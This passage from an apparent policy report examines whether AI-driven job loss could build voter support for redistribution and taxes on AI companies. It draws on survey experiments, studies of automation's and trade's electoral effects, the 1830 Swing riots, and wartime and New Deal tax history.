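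*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June, comes closer to this question than the job-loss studies do. The plan was to tell half of about 1,500 people that economists think AI may raise the returns on assets such as shares and data centres, which wealthier households mostly own. Everyone would then answer questions about wealth inequality and taxes on capital. The experiment focuses on who owns the machines, which matters more for a wealth tax or public stake than the risk of losing a job does.

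Voters may also see automation as nobody's fault. Karen Jeffrey reported in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2021) that rhetoric stressing unfairness moved people towards redistribution more than plain information did. The stated cause of job losses also mattered in Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik's *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (2020), in which Americans read about layoffs at a factory and chose between no government action, payments to the workers and trade protection. Bad management was the only cause that made people more likely to choose payments. This suggests that blaming a company's decisions may help the case for compensation more than blaming technology does.

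AI companies may be easier to blame than the makers of factory robots, because most people had never heard of a robot manufacturer but can name several chatbots and perhaps the men who run the companies that make them. A chief executive who predicts mass job loss while preparing to sell shares is also easier to blame than a machine. It is still unclear whether anger at these companies would become support for redistribution, because it could just as well lead to fines, lawsuits or bans.

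### Whether foreigners get the blame

In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, many more people wanted trade protection when layoffs had a foreign cause, especially if the jobs had gone to a poorer country. In *Robots, Foreigners, and Foreign Robots*, Stephen Chaudoin and Michael-David Mangini separated the effect of automation from that of foreign involvement. They also found stronger support for trade barriers when the threat came from abroad.

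Zhang's experiments suggest that telling people the true cause of job losses doesn't redirect their anger. Even after reading that automation was by far the greater risk to their jobs, people kept their views against immigration and trade, as Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported. This doesn't mean that automation had caused those views. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022) found that American workers at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free trade and immigration, but that finding comes from ordinary survey data, and such workers differ from others in many ways that could explain it.

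Wu's follow-up experiment, *"Restrict Foreigners, Not Robots"* (2023), found that partisans respond differently to the threat of automation. Republicans in particular turned towards limits on foreign workers and goods more than limits on the technology. If AI has the same effect, a wave of job losses could strengthen demands for tariffs and deportations at least as much as demands for redistribution. Candidates would have a reason to encourage this. Battiston and colleagues report that, in a study by Sophie Borwein and colleagues (2024), promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring.

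Blaming foreigners for job losses may be harder when AI is the cause, because the best-known AI companies are American and the office workers most exposed to AI tend to be more liberal on immigration than factory workers. But Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, found some link between beliefs about AI and views on immigration when they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. The largest group, 37.5%, expected AI to replace workers' skills, lower wages and benefit only companies. Compared with people who expected AI to make workers more productive, this group was more likely to support taxing and regulating AI, and cutting immigration. These are correlations, and the randomised part of the survey, which told some people how AI could benefit different kinds of workers, barely changed anyone's beliefs.

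In an earlier study of the two countries, the same lead researchers compared AI with globalisation and found that political preferences were correlated with beliefs about how AI would affect the labour market (Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, 2025). So a basis for political division over AI seems to exist, even though a single message does little to create that division.

### How much party matters

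Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between their speeches' effects on left-wing and right-wing respondents. That is encouraging for building a cross-party coalition, but the speeches came from a fictitious politician, and real proposals have real sponsors. In Verasight's survey, naming Bernie Sanders lowered Republicans' support for the AI stock transfer by eleven points, about three times the effect of Battiston's pessimistic speech on Americans' support for redistribution. The two surveys are only roughly comparable because they asked about different policies, but party cues could plausibly cancel out any support that fear adds.

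Party lines on AI only partly match those on tax, however. In Borwein and Magistro's survey, Americans who expected AI to replace workers were more likely than the optimists to have voted for Trump in 2020, even though they were also more supportive of taxing AI. *They're Coming for You!* (Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, 2023), which reports a separate American survey, found that Republicans who expected to lose their jobs to automation were somewhat more favourable to basic income than other Republicans, while Democrats favoured it whether or not they felt threatened. If fear caused that difference, it would mainly add Republican votes, which a bill needing sixty senators lacks.

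Some evidence also suggests that exposure to AI can reduce support for redistribution. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which combines surveys and experiments in western Europe, argues that workers who expect AI to raise their pay have less reason to want redistribution. People in exposed occupations were more likely to support the mainstream right. Their politics could change quickly if they started losing their jobs, but until then some of the people most exposed to AI may vote against redistribution.

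### What a few minutes of reading leaves out

These experiments are a poor test of what people would want during mass unemployment, because the treatments are so weak. The speeches in Battiston's experiment made no significant difference to people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job, so the experiment can't show what people would want if they really expected to lose it. People could still respond strongly to actual job losses, even though these experiments found weak effects.

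People in the control group, who read no warning, have also heard about AI before, and most already expect it to eliminate jobs. An experiment therefore measures the effect of one more warning on top of years of news coverage. That effect could be very small even if the coverage as a whole has changed many minds.

In other respects, the experiments may overstate the effect of a message. Researchers pay people to read a text that most would otherwise skip, and many experiments don't include a reply from an opponent. Participants also don't have to weigh their worry about AI against their views on abortion or immigration, as they would when voting.

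Haslberger and colleagues note that information experiments often fail to change behaviour even where real exposure to technology does. Someone who loses a job spends savings, applies for work for months and finds out how much unemployment insurance pays. They may talk to former colleagues in the same position, join a union or hear from a candidate who offers an explanation. Survey respondents only read about job loss, alone at a screen. Long unemployment could increase support for redistribution much more than any text has. It could also make people angry at foreigners or lead them to stop voting.

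## Studies of voters and protest after earlier economic shocks

Researchers study past shocks that hit some workers and places harder than others, such as the job losses caused by robots, Chinese imports and recessions since the 1990s. People who lost their jobs tended to want more help from the state, at least for a while, but the hardest-hit places often moved towards the nationalist right. In 1830, many of England's farm labourers, who had no vote, smashed machines in protest.

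### How researchers isolate the effect of a shock

A town that loses factory jobs may already have been changing in other ways, so researchers can't tell from its votes alone what the job losses did. Most of these studies compare places that were exposed to a national shock to different degrees because of their existing industries. Suppose car plants employ 30% of workers in one region and 5% in another, and car makers across the country install 20 robots per thousand of their workers. The first region's predicted exposure is 6 robots per thousand workers, and the second's is 1. If the first region then swings four points further towards a party, the estimated effect is 0.8 points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

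That estimate could still be wrong if car makers bought robots because of something that also changed votes, such as a strike or a fall in sales. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, dealt with this by using the pace of robot adoption in other countries, which a strike in one country is unlikely to affect. Studies of Chinese imports similarly use other rich countries' imports from China.

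The method still has weaknesses, and *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several of them for its own estimates. Exposure is a prediction, and nobody has checked which employers adopted the technology. Regions with many car plants may differ from others in other ways that affect votes. People also commute and move away, so a shock in one region can affect its neighbours.

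A more important limit for AI is that the method measures only differences between places, so it would detect no effect if news about a technology frightened the whole country equally.

### Risk, job loss and support for redistribution

The insurance models predict that people whose jobs are at risk will want more redistribution. Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, tested this with surveys of 64,639 people in 17 western European countries between 2002 and 2012. They scored occupations by how routine the tasks were, because computers most easily take over work that follows step-by-step rules. Office clerks had the most routine jobs and general managers the least. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income.

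People in more routine jobs agreed slightly more. An increase of one standard deviation in routineness, roughly the difference between a building worker and a machine operator, was associated with a score 0.05 points higher, when the average was 3.66. Even the full difference in routineness between general managers and office clerks implies a gap of about 0.16 points. People with half the average income scored about 0.2 points higher than people with one and a half times the average.

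The result held under two dozen changes to the analysis. Routine work also didn't predict trust in the police or the legal system, so the result probably didn't just reflect general discontent. But people choose their occupations, and the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as their risk changed.

The most relevant finding for AI is that doing more routine work raised support for redistribution more than twice as much among people earning 175% of the average as among people earning half of it. It had no clear effect among the very poorest. This is consistent with people who have more to lose wanting more insurance. Thewissen and Rueda see a possible coalition between low-paid workers in safe jobs and well-paid workers in jobs at risk. The coalition would be uneasy, since their estimates imply that even among office clerks, the better-off wanted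 less redistribution than the worse-off.

Losing a job changes opinions far more than working in a risky occupation does. Margalit (2013) compared the same Americans' views before and after the Great Recession reached them, using four surveys between July 2007 and March 2011. Losing a job raised the probability of supporting more welfare spending by 22 to 25 percentage points. He also tracked people whose income fell and people who felt less secure in their jobs, but job loss had the main effect. People who lost jobs hardly changed their views on global warming and cultural values, which makes it more likely that the loss itself changed their views on welfare.

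Support for welfare spending rose much more among Republicans and independents who lost their jobs than among Democrats who did, partly, but not only, because Democrats already supported it. Unemployment therefore narrowed the gap between the parties' supporters. But support fell again once people found work, especially among those on the right. A Swedish study by Linna Marten found nearly the same pattern, so the pattern may not depend on America's thin safety net.

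Nationally, however, support for helping the needy and the unemployed fell among supporters of both parties and among independents, which Margalit attributes to worry about deficits and future taxes. This could happen because relatively few voters lost their jobs. American unemployment rose by about five percentage points in that recession. If five voters in every hundred become 23 points more likely to support welfare spending, national support rises by only about one point, and a slight fall in support among the other 95 can cancel it.

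AI could break this pattern in two ways. If displaced workers never found comparable jobs, their support for welfare spending would have less reason to fade. And if company profits rose while jobs disappeared, other voters would have less reason to think that the country couldn't afford to help. But fear of losing a job seems to affect support much less than actually losing one, and a series of short spells of unemployment would probably not create a lasting majority for more welfare spending.

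### Where the votes went

People who want more welfare spending do not necessarily vote for the parties that offer it. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, studied voters in western Europe. A person's current job is a poor measure of exposure because robots may already have pushed them out of a better one. A man who would once have assembled cars may now guard a warehouse. So the researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before automation, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

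People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and the effects of globalisation. In Colantone and Stanig's earlier study of a related shock, *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), a one-standard-deviation increase in a region's exposure to Chinese imports added just under two percentage points to the radical right's vote share. That was a large gain for parties that typically won well under a tenth of the vote at the time, though it was a small change in the electorate as a whole.

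In the United States, *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 where local industries had adopted more robots. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

The economist David Autor and his co-authors similarly calculated that Clinton would have won the same three states if imports from China had grown half as much. Both estimates could be right, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so any factor that swayed one voter in a hundred could have decided the result. Neither calculation implies that job losses explain most of his support.

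*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) is more informative about redistribution. It covers congressional elections from 2000 to 2016. Districts more exposed to Chinese import competition became more likely to elect a conservative Republican if they began with a white majority or a Republican representative. Exposed districts that began with a non-white majority or a Democratic representative became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. The main losers were moderate Democrats, some of the legislators most likely to make deals. The same kind of economic loss thus led to demands for very different remedies, depending on who lived in a district and how they already voted.

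Autor and colleagues describe their evidence as "strong though not definitive". But over the whole period, exposed counties moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections.

The political effect also depends on the type of crisis. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% to 13%. The far left made no comparable gain. Parliaments split into more parties and governments lost seats, which makes large new laws harder to pass when more people need them. No such pattern followed ordinary recessions or severe shocks that did not start in the financial system.

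The reason banking crises are different is less certain. One explanation Funke and colleagues consider is that voters see an ordinary recession as bad luck but blame a banking crisis on elites, whom governments then rescue with public money. Job losses from AI would resemble a banking crisis in one respect, because voters could name the people who gained. A collapse in the value of AI companies would be much more like a banking crisis, especially if the government bailed out their lenders.

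### Why economic loss so often helped the right

On economic grounds alone, people who lose work should move towards parties that promise more generous benefits. In the United States, some did at first. Yi Che and colleagues studied congressional elections between 1992 and 2010 and found that counties more exposed to Chinese competition became relatively more Democratic. At the time, Democrats in Congress were more likely than Republicans to support limits on imports and help for people who lost out. Trump later took over the promise to restrict trade. The two studies used different measures and periods, so they can't be compared cleanly, but voters may have been following whichever party offered to stop the damage.

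Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he and his colleagues suspected the decline of unions was one reason the reaction took a right-wing form. A union can give members the left's view, that their employer is to blame and that bargaining or higher benefits would help. Anelli and other researchers later found that between 2002 and 2018, union membership fell in the western European regions most exposed to robots. The fall came mostly from workers moving from unionised industries to others, with no clear decline within the exposed industries. This supports Stanig's premise that unions declined, but it doesn't show that the same workers would have voted for the left if they had kept their unions.

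Automation may also make people doubt that politics can help. In *We Were The Robots*, Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation were less satisfied with government and democracy and felt less able to influence politics. These attitudes help a party that promises to remove those in power more than one that proposes a large new tax.

Status seems to matter as well as money. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Thomas Kurer followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over time and found that the populist right drew support mainly from people who still had routine jobs but saw their place in society slipping, rather than from people who had become unemployed. Cash payments don't restore a lost place in society, and accepting them may feel like confirmation of the loss. Kurer's finding weakens the case that fear of AI will produce redistribution, because the workers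 who turned to the populist right feared a loss they had not yet suffered.

Governments can also make the reaction worse by cutting benefits. Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) found that support for the UK Independence Party rose most in places and among people hit by the welfare cuts that began in 2010. Fetzer estimated that Remain might have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. If such cuts push people towards the nationalist right, protecting benefits might keep some from moving that way, although the study tested only the cuts.

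However, people can vote for the radical right without voting against redistribution. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* describes Europe's populist right as increasingly in favour of welfare, and several of these parties defend generous pensions while trying to deny benefits to immigrants. Trump promised in 2016 not to cut Social Security. Economic loss could therefore lead to more spending on citizens and tighter borders, without a wealth tax or public ownership.

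The movement to the right can also reverse. *Working-Class Voters Shifted Toward Democratic and Independent Candidates* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, reports that this shift happened in nearly every Senate race in November. In *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, the political scientist David Hopkins points out that everyone else moved the same way, which suggests a general reaction against the president's party.

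### When new machines led to riots

The best-documented case of machines causing unrest began in the English countryside in the summer of 1830. Threshing, the work of separating grain from the stalk, had kept farm labourers employed through the winter. A machine could finish months of that work in weeks. In about 3,000 incidents over the next two years, labourers broke machines, burned farm buildings or sent landowners threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing".

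Many things made labourers angry in 1830, including bad harvests and stingy poor relief. To find out how much threshing machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements to identify farms that had them, then compared parishes with and without the machines. Riots were roughly twice as common in parishes with machines.

Farmers might have bought machines because their workers were already troublesome, so the researchers also compared areas with different soils. Heavy soils suit wheat, and early machines worked best on wheat, so farmers on heavy soil had a reason to buy them that was unrelated to their workers' behaviour. This comparison also showed that the machines caused riots. It assumes that soil has no other link to unrest, which is debatable because wheat farming depends on seasonal labour even without machines.

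Some parishes with machines had no riots. Unrest was lower where labourers could find other work and higher where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poor. The same technology was much less dangerous when people had something to fall back on, which gives even people who don't care about fairness a reason to support unemployment benefits.

*Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's paper, reported that new technology spread more slowly in the riot areas for decades afterwards, and that inventors there took out fewer patents. These effects are not what a supporter of redistribution would want. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

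Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites share power because they fear revolt. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this by studying whether the riots also changed who could vote. Most of the rioting they studied took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election decided whether Parliament would reform itself. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that politicians who favoured reform won a larger share of the seats in 1831 where there had been more riots nearby. Voters were a small, mostly propertied minority, so the riots seem to have persuaded some who feared the labourers that concessions were safer.

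A later paper by the same researchers, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), complicates this. It examines how each member of the House of Commons voted on 22 March 1831, when the reform bill passed that stage by a single vote. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part, and some members backed the bill because their counties would gain seats. Urban violence had some influence but rural violence had none, so the Swing riots appear to have influenced voters near the burning farms more than members of Parliament. Because the margin was one vote, almost any of these influences could have decided the result.

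The labourers who rioted gained little. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief harsher, pushing people who needed help into workhouses. This fits badly with the idea that elites give power to the people who threaten them, because they gave it to a different group, which then helped to cut the rioters' benefits.

In *Austerity and Anarchy*, a study of European countries from 1919 to 2008, Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that demonstrations, strikes and riots became more frequent when governments cut spending. If AI reduced wages, and so tax revenue, and governments responded by cutting benefits, the cuts might cause more unrest than the technology.

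### Whether AI would affect votes in the same way

Nearly all of these findings come from factory and farm workers, whereas the workers exposed to AI are mainly office workers, who tend to live in different places. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) scored American counties by how much of their work people already did with Anthropic's Claude, giving full automation more weight than assistance. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 contained three-quarters of the group's population. Muro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation reflecting where graduates live and what work they do.

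If AI job losses affect congressional elections as Chinese imports did, Democratic places that lose jobs will elect more left-wing Democrats. That would strengthen support for a wealth tax or public ownership within the party but add few seats, since Democrats already hold most of these districts. It would also do little to win over the Republican senators needed to reach 60 votes for a bill. Arizona and Georgia are exceptions because both are closely contested and among the 15 states most exposed to AI. Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where robots and imports may have helped elect Trump, are only moderately exposed.

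Graduates are more likely to vote than factory workers. In 2020 about three-quarters of Americans with a bachelor's degree voted, compared with just over half of those with only a high school diploma. Jacobin's *The Democratic Coalition Still Has a Class Problem* (2026) notes that graduates made up an unusually large share of the midterm electorate too. Their opinions can also change a lot. White graduates consistently supported Republicans before the 2010s and now lean clearly towards Democrats, according to Hopkins. But that change began before AI threatened their jobs, and it doesn't show that they would accept paying higher taxes.

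The closest American evidence so far on AI and votes concerns jobs that AI created. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared counties by how much employers' demand for workers with AI skills grew between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. A one-standard-deviation increase, or a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in AI jobs' share of local vacancies, raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

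Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons. Moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a better local economy, and the new jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. They found the first effect mainly in Republican-leaning areas and the second mainly in Democratic ones. The shift in votes seems implausibly large for so small a change in job advertisements. It may partly reflect other differences between counties with and without technology companies, although the researchers tried to rule these out. If voters were rewarding the president's party, an AI boom in 2028 would help Republicans.

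European studies disagree about whether AI exposure helps the radical right. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranjit Lall found that workers in exposed occupations were less likely to support either the left or the populist right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, found that exposed workers were more likely to support the radical right. It measured exposure by comparing occupations' tasks with the technology described in patents, so it may have counted different workers as exposed. Its surveys also ended in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

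A third study, *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, separates exposure to AI from complementarity, meaning how far AI helps workers instead of replacing them. Support for redistribution and for right-wing populists was lower where exposure was combined with complementarity.

If employers start replacing workers whom AI now helps, Thewissen and Rueda's finding on income suggests that the well-paid among them will want redistribution more than their salaries would predict, and Margalit's suggests that Republicans will change their minds most. Kurer's finding suggests otherwise, since a lawyer or programmer whose profession is losing prestige may resent it as much as a machinist did. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that through 2025 Democratic and Republican workers did not clearly differ in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. By early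 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, and differences in education and occupation did not explain it.

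## How steep taxes and large transfers were enacted in the past

Economic hardship alone has rarely brought steep taxes on the rich. In most rich democracies, the largest increases came with the two world wars. The United States also raised its top rate sharply during the Great Depression, when it created Social Security. It sent out money fastest during the 2020 pandemic.

### What the world wars did to top tax rates

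*Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of *Taxing the Rich* (2016) by the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage, compares top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries, mostly in western Europe and North America, from 1800 to 2013. A top rate is what people in the highest bracket owe on their last dollar, so it can mislead if hardly anyone earns enough to reach that bracket. In the six countries where Scheve and Stasavage could check, the top income tax rate was usually a good guide to what rich people actually paid.

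Top tax rates were very low in the nineteenth century, rose steeply in the first half of the twentieth and then fell. The spread of voting rights doesn't explain the rise well, although many countries gave all men the vote at around the time it began. The legal scholar Hemel, in *Taxation as Compensation*, a critical review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, notes that in 1900 the average top income tax rate was lower in countries where all men could vote than in countries where they couldn't. Rates also didn't rise significantly in the ten years after a country gave all men the vote. Inequality doesn't explain much either, because Scheve and Stasavage found only very weak evidence that governments taxed the rich more when inequality was high. Both findings count against Meltzer and Richard's model.

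Mass mobilisation for war had a far larger effect. In countries that raised mass armies for the First World War, the average top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In the other countries it rose from 10% to 17%, a rise 52 percentage points smaller. The difference was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates started higher and partly because countries that stayed out also raised theirs.

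The American rates below come from FRED's *U.S Individual Income Tax*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Year | Top US income tax rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 7% | Before the country prepared for war |
| 1918 | 77% | First World War |
| 1925 | 25% | After peacetime tax cuts |
| 1932 | 63% | Depression and a large budget deficit |
| 1936 | 79% | Roosevelt's tax on the largest incomes takes effect |
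| 1944 | 94% | Second World War |
| 1948 | 82% | After peacetime tax cuts |
| 1952 | 92% | Korean War |
| 1965 | 70% | After the tax cut of 1964 |
| 1988 | 28% | After the tax reform of 1986 |
| 2018 | 37% | After the tax cut of 2017 |

The top US income tax rate rose by 38 percentage points in 1932, in peacetime, and by only 15 during the Second World War. But the 79% rate of 1936 applied only to income above $5 million, and during the war Congress lowered that threshold to $200,000. It also extended income tax to most of the workforce, and the number of taxpayers grew from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. *Income taxes and redistribution in the early twentieth century* (2026) found that income tax in Sweden, Britain and the United States became more progressive in the First World War but less so in the Second, when governments raised much more from everyone.

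Scheve and Stasavage think the wars changed what voters considered fair. People disagree about whether the rich should pay a higher rate because they can afford it, but far more accept that the state should treat citizens as equals. During the wars, governments sent some men to fight while others stayed at home and profited from military orders. A steep tax on the rich could compensate for that, and Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. Arguments for compensation made up less than 6% of the fairness arguments in British parliamentary debates on tax before the First World War, and 62% once it had begun.

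On this account, top tax rates fell because the argument weakened as the wars receded into the past. Yet total tax revenue in these countries rose from an average of 20% of GDP in 1950 to 43% by the end of the century. Higgs's ratchet may therefore describe the size of government fairly well, but it does not seem to apply to steep taxes on the rich.

### Doubts about the compensation argument

Hemel accepts that the wars raised taxes on the rich but doubts that the aim was to compensate for the rich avoiding the fighting. If young men were risking their lives, fairness would seem to require more from everyone who stayed at home, not only the rich. The timing also fits that explanation poorly. Britain's top rate peaked at 60% in 1920 and 1921, after the fighting had ended, and the American top rate stayed above 90% for a decade after the Korean War. By then, many of the men paying it had fought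 in the Second World War, so it could hardly have made up for avoiding service.

He suggests that bargaining power may have mattered more than fairness. Armies needed huge numbers of men, most of whom were not rich, and governments had to offer them something in return. If that is right, automation would have nearly the opposite effect to a world war, because it makes ordinary people's labour less scarce.

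War debt is another possible cause, since some governments borrowed more than 150% of GDP and had to tax whoever had money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separates the effect of debt from that of sacrifice by comparing places within Britain, which shared the same debt but lost very different proportions of their men. He matched the home addresses of about 839,000 British soldiers killed in the First World War to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. MPs from the worst-hit places were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed such taxes.

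This is the best evidence for the compensation argument, because it connects losses to votes in Parliament. It doesn't show that debt was unimportant, and Tchaouchev thinks compensation and debt probably both mattered. He also cites a German study in which places with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right, so shared sacrifice does not always help the parties that want to tax the rich.

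Even mass mobilisation for war did not always raise taxes on the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised these taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. In *War mobilization or war destruction?* (2019), Lukas Haffert found that governments raised top tax rates much less if the war had destroyed much of their country's capital, because they needed investors to rebuild it. Both results are discouraging for a tax on AI, because AI companies have plenty of money to fight it and many politicians in both parties believe the country needs their investment to stay ahead of China.

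The effects of fear of revolution are harder to separate from those of war because the two came at the same time. Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue in *Reforming to Survive* that the Russian Revolution of 1917 made elites elsewhere take the threat of revolution seriously and offer new social policies. Top tax rates were also rising fastest in that period.

### Whether AI companies owe the public for its work

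Bernie Sanders makes a similar argument for public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article from June 2026. He writes that AI "is built on our collective intelligence", by which he means books, songs, computer code, journalism and conversations. He argues that companies mostly used this material without permission or payment, so the public should share in the wealth it generates.

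President Franklin Roosevelt made a very similar case in his 1935 tax message to Congress, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1935* (1935) reprints. He argued that "the people in the mass have inevitably helped to make large fortunes possible". He added that large incomes also came from advantages provided by the government, which therefore had a duty to restrict those incomes.

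The compensation theory requires that second point. Sanders complains mainly about what companies took, whereas Scheve and Stasavage's argument is about what the state did. An experiment suggests that this difference matters. The University at Buffalo's *When do people support taxing the rich?* describes how Mariana Alvarado, Pablo Querubin, Scheve and Stasavage gave nearly 4,000 people in Britain information about the COVID-19 pandemic. Support for taxing the rich did not rise among people who read only that the pandemic had hurt the poor more than the rich. It did rise among those who also read that the government was responsible, either because it had imposed lockdowns or because it had failed to tax excess profits.

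Two of these researchers were testing their own theory, and a short text is again a weak treatment. Still, the result about excess profits is useful to Sanders's side, because it suggests voters may hold the state responsible for what it failed to do. A campaign could say that the government paid for much of the early research, gave data centres tax breaks and let companies train on other people's work. The researchers also report that compensation arguments seem to divide left and right less than other arguments for taxing the rich.

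However, the sacrifice is much less obvious than in a war, when families lost sons. Most people whose old forum posts helped train a chatbot lost nothing they would notice, and the job loss they fear is a different kind of loss. Authors and artists have a more specific claim, but courts and private deals can satisfy it without giving the general public anything. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

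In a more recent peacetime case, the bank rescues during the 2008 financial crisis gave voters good reason to think that the state had favoured the rich. Countries that suffered a financial crisis raised their top income tax rates by about 4 percentage points as a result, less than a tenth of the effect of the First World War. An argument that AI companies owe the public something might therefore help to pass a moderate tax, but it is much less likely to justify taking half of their shares.

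### The Depression and the laws of 1935

The largest American tax increase of the Depression was meant to reduce the deficit, and it passed before unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. Congress had spent the 1920s cutting the top income tax rate from its wartime peak. *The Republican Roots of New Deal Tax Policy* (Thorndike, 2003) recounts that revenue then collapsed and President Herbert Hoover, a Republican, asked for a major tax rise. Democratic leaders supported him and tried to add a national sales tax, but their own members revolted. The Revenue Act of 1932 raised the top rate from 25% to 63% and taxed many ordinary purchases. Thorndike calls it the largest peacetime tax increase the country had seen.

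A depression would probably not lead to steep taxes in this way today. In 1932 leaders of both parties believed that a government should balance its budget even in a depression. Modern governments borrow in a slump, so they can help the unemployed without raising taxes at the time.

By 1934 people with much more radical plans had large followings. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana launched Share Our Wealth, which would have capped fortunes at a few million dollars and guaranteed every family a home, a basic income and some property. He claimed it had more than seven million members. A secret poll for the Democratic Party suggested he could win about a tenth of the vote as a third-party candidate for president, perhaps enough to make Roosevelt lose some states.

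Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, wanted the government to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who gave up work and spent the money within a month. A tax on every business transaction would pay for it. Around ten million people were old enough, so the full cost would have been about $24 billion a year, roughly a third of everything the country produced. Townsend clubs attracted about two million members, and millions more people signed petitions.

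Congress passed neither plan, and the Social Security Act of August 1935 offered far less. It created pensions for retired workers, unemployment insurance run by the states, and federal grants to help states support poor old people. Workers and their employers paid for the pensions through a new payroll tax, which began in 1937, three years before the first monthly pension. The law excluded farm and domestic workers, a group that included most Black workers. At the end of 1940, only about 220,000 people were receiving the new monthly benefits.

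Roosevelt's tax bill was partly an answer to Long. According to The Saturday Evening Post (2011), Roosevelt hoped to win back voters with a proposal that he knew Congress would cut down. The final law raised the top rate from 63% to 79%, but only on income above $5 million, which only John D. Rockefeller earned. Even the House version, which raised rates on incomes above $50,000, would have increased the tax on a married man earning $100,000 only from about $30,600 to $32,500. According to EBSCO's *Revenue Acts*, the top estate tax rate rose to 70%, and the richest 1% of taxpayers paid an average of 16.4% of their income. The 95% of families who had never paid federal income tax still paid none. In *The Limits of Symbolic Reform* (1984), the historian Mark Leff called New Deal taxation largely symbolic because taxes on wages and ordinary purchases raised so much more than taxes on the rich.

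Long and Townsend probably made Social Security more urgent and helped to protect it in Congress, but specialists had been preparing it for years, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, later recalled him saying that Congress could not withstand the pressure for the Townsend Plan unless it had a solid system of old-age insurance to offer instead. Edwin Amenta's *When Movements Matter* (2006) also credits the pension movement with much of the political impetus behind early old-age policy. But Roosevelt had appointed the committee that designed Social Security in June 1934, before Townsend's movement reached its peak. Wisconsin already had an unemployment insurance law, and more than half of the states had some kind of old-age pension.

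Democrats also had enormous majorities after the 1934 elections, with 322 of 435 House seats and 69 of 96 Senate seats. Ending a filibuster then took two-thirds of the senators voting, so Democrats could do it without Republican votes if they stayed united. The House passed the Social Security Act by 372 votes to 33 and the Senate by 77 to 6. The law was more contested than those votes suggest. Most House Republicans had first voted to strip out the old-age insurance, and many of them supported the final bill only after that vote failed. In January 2027, Democrats will have far smaller majorities and face a hostile president.

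Social Security lasted partly because workers paid into it through a payroll tax, the feature that most limited its redistribution. They felt they had earned their pensions, and Roosevelt later said that because of those contributions "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The programme was also permanent law, so opponents needed a new law to end it. Congress added survivors' benefits in 1939, raised payments sharply in 1950 and added disability insurance in 1956. The programme now pays about 70 million people.

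### Pandemic aid and the child tax credit

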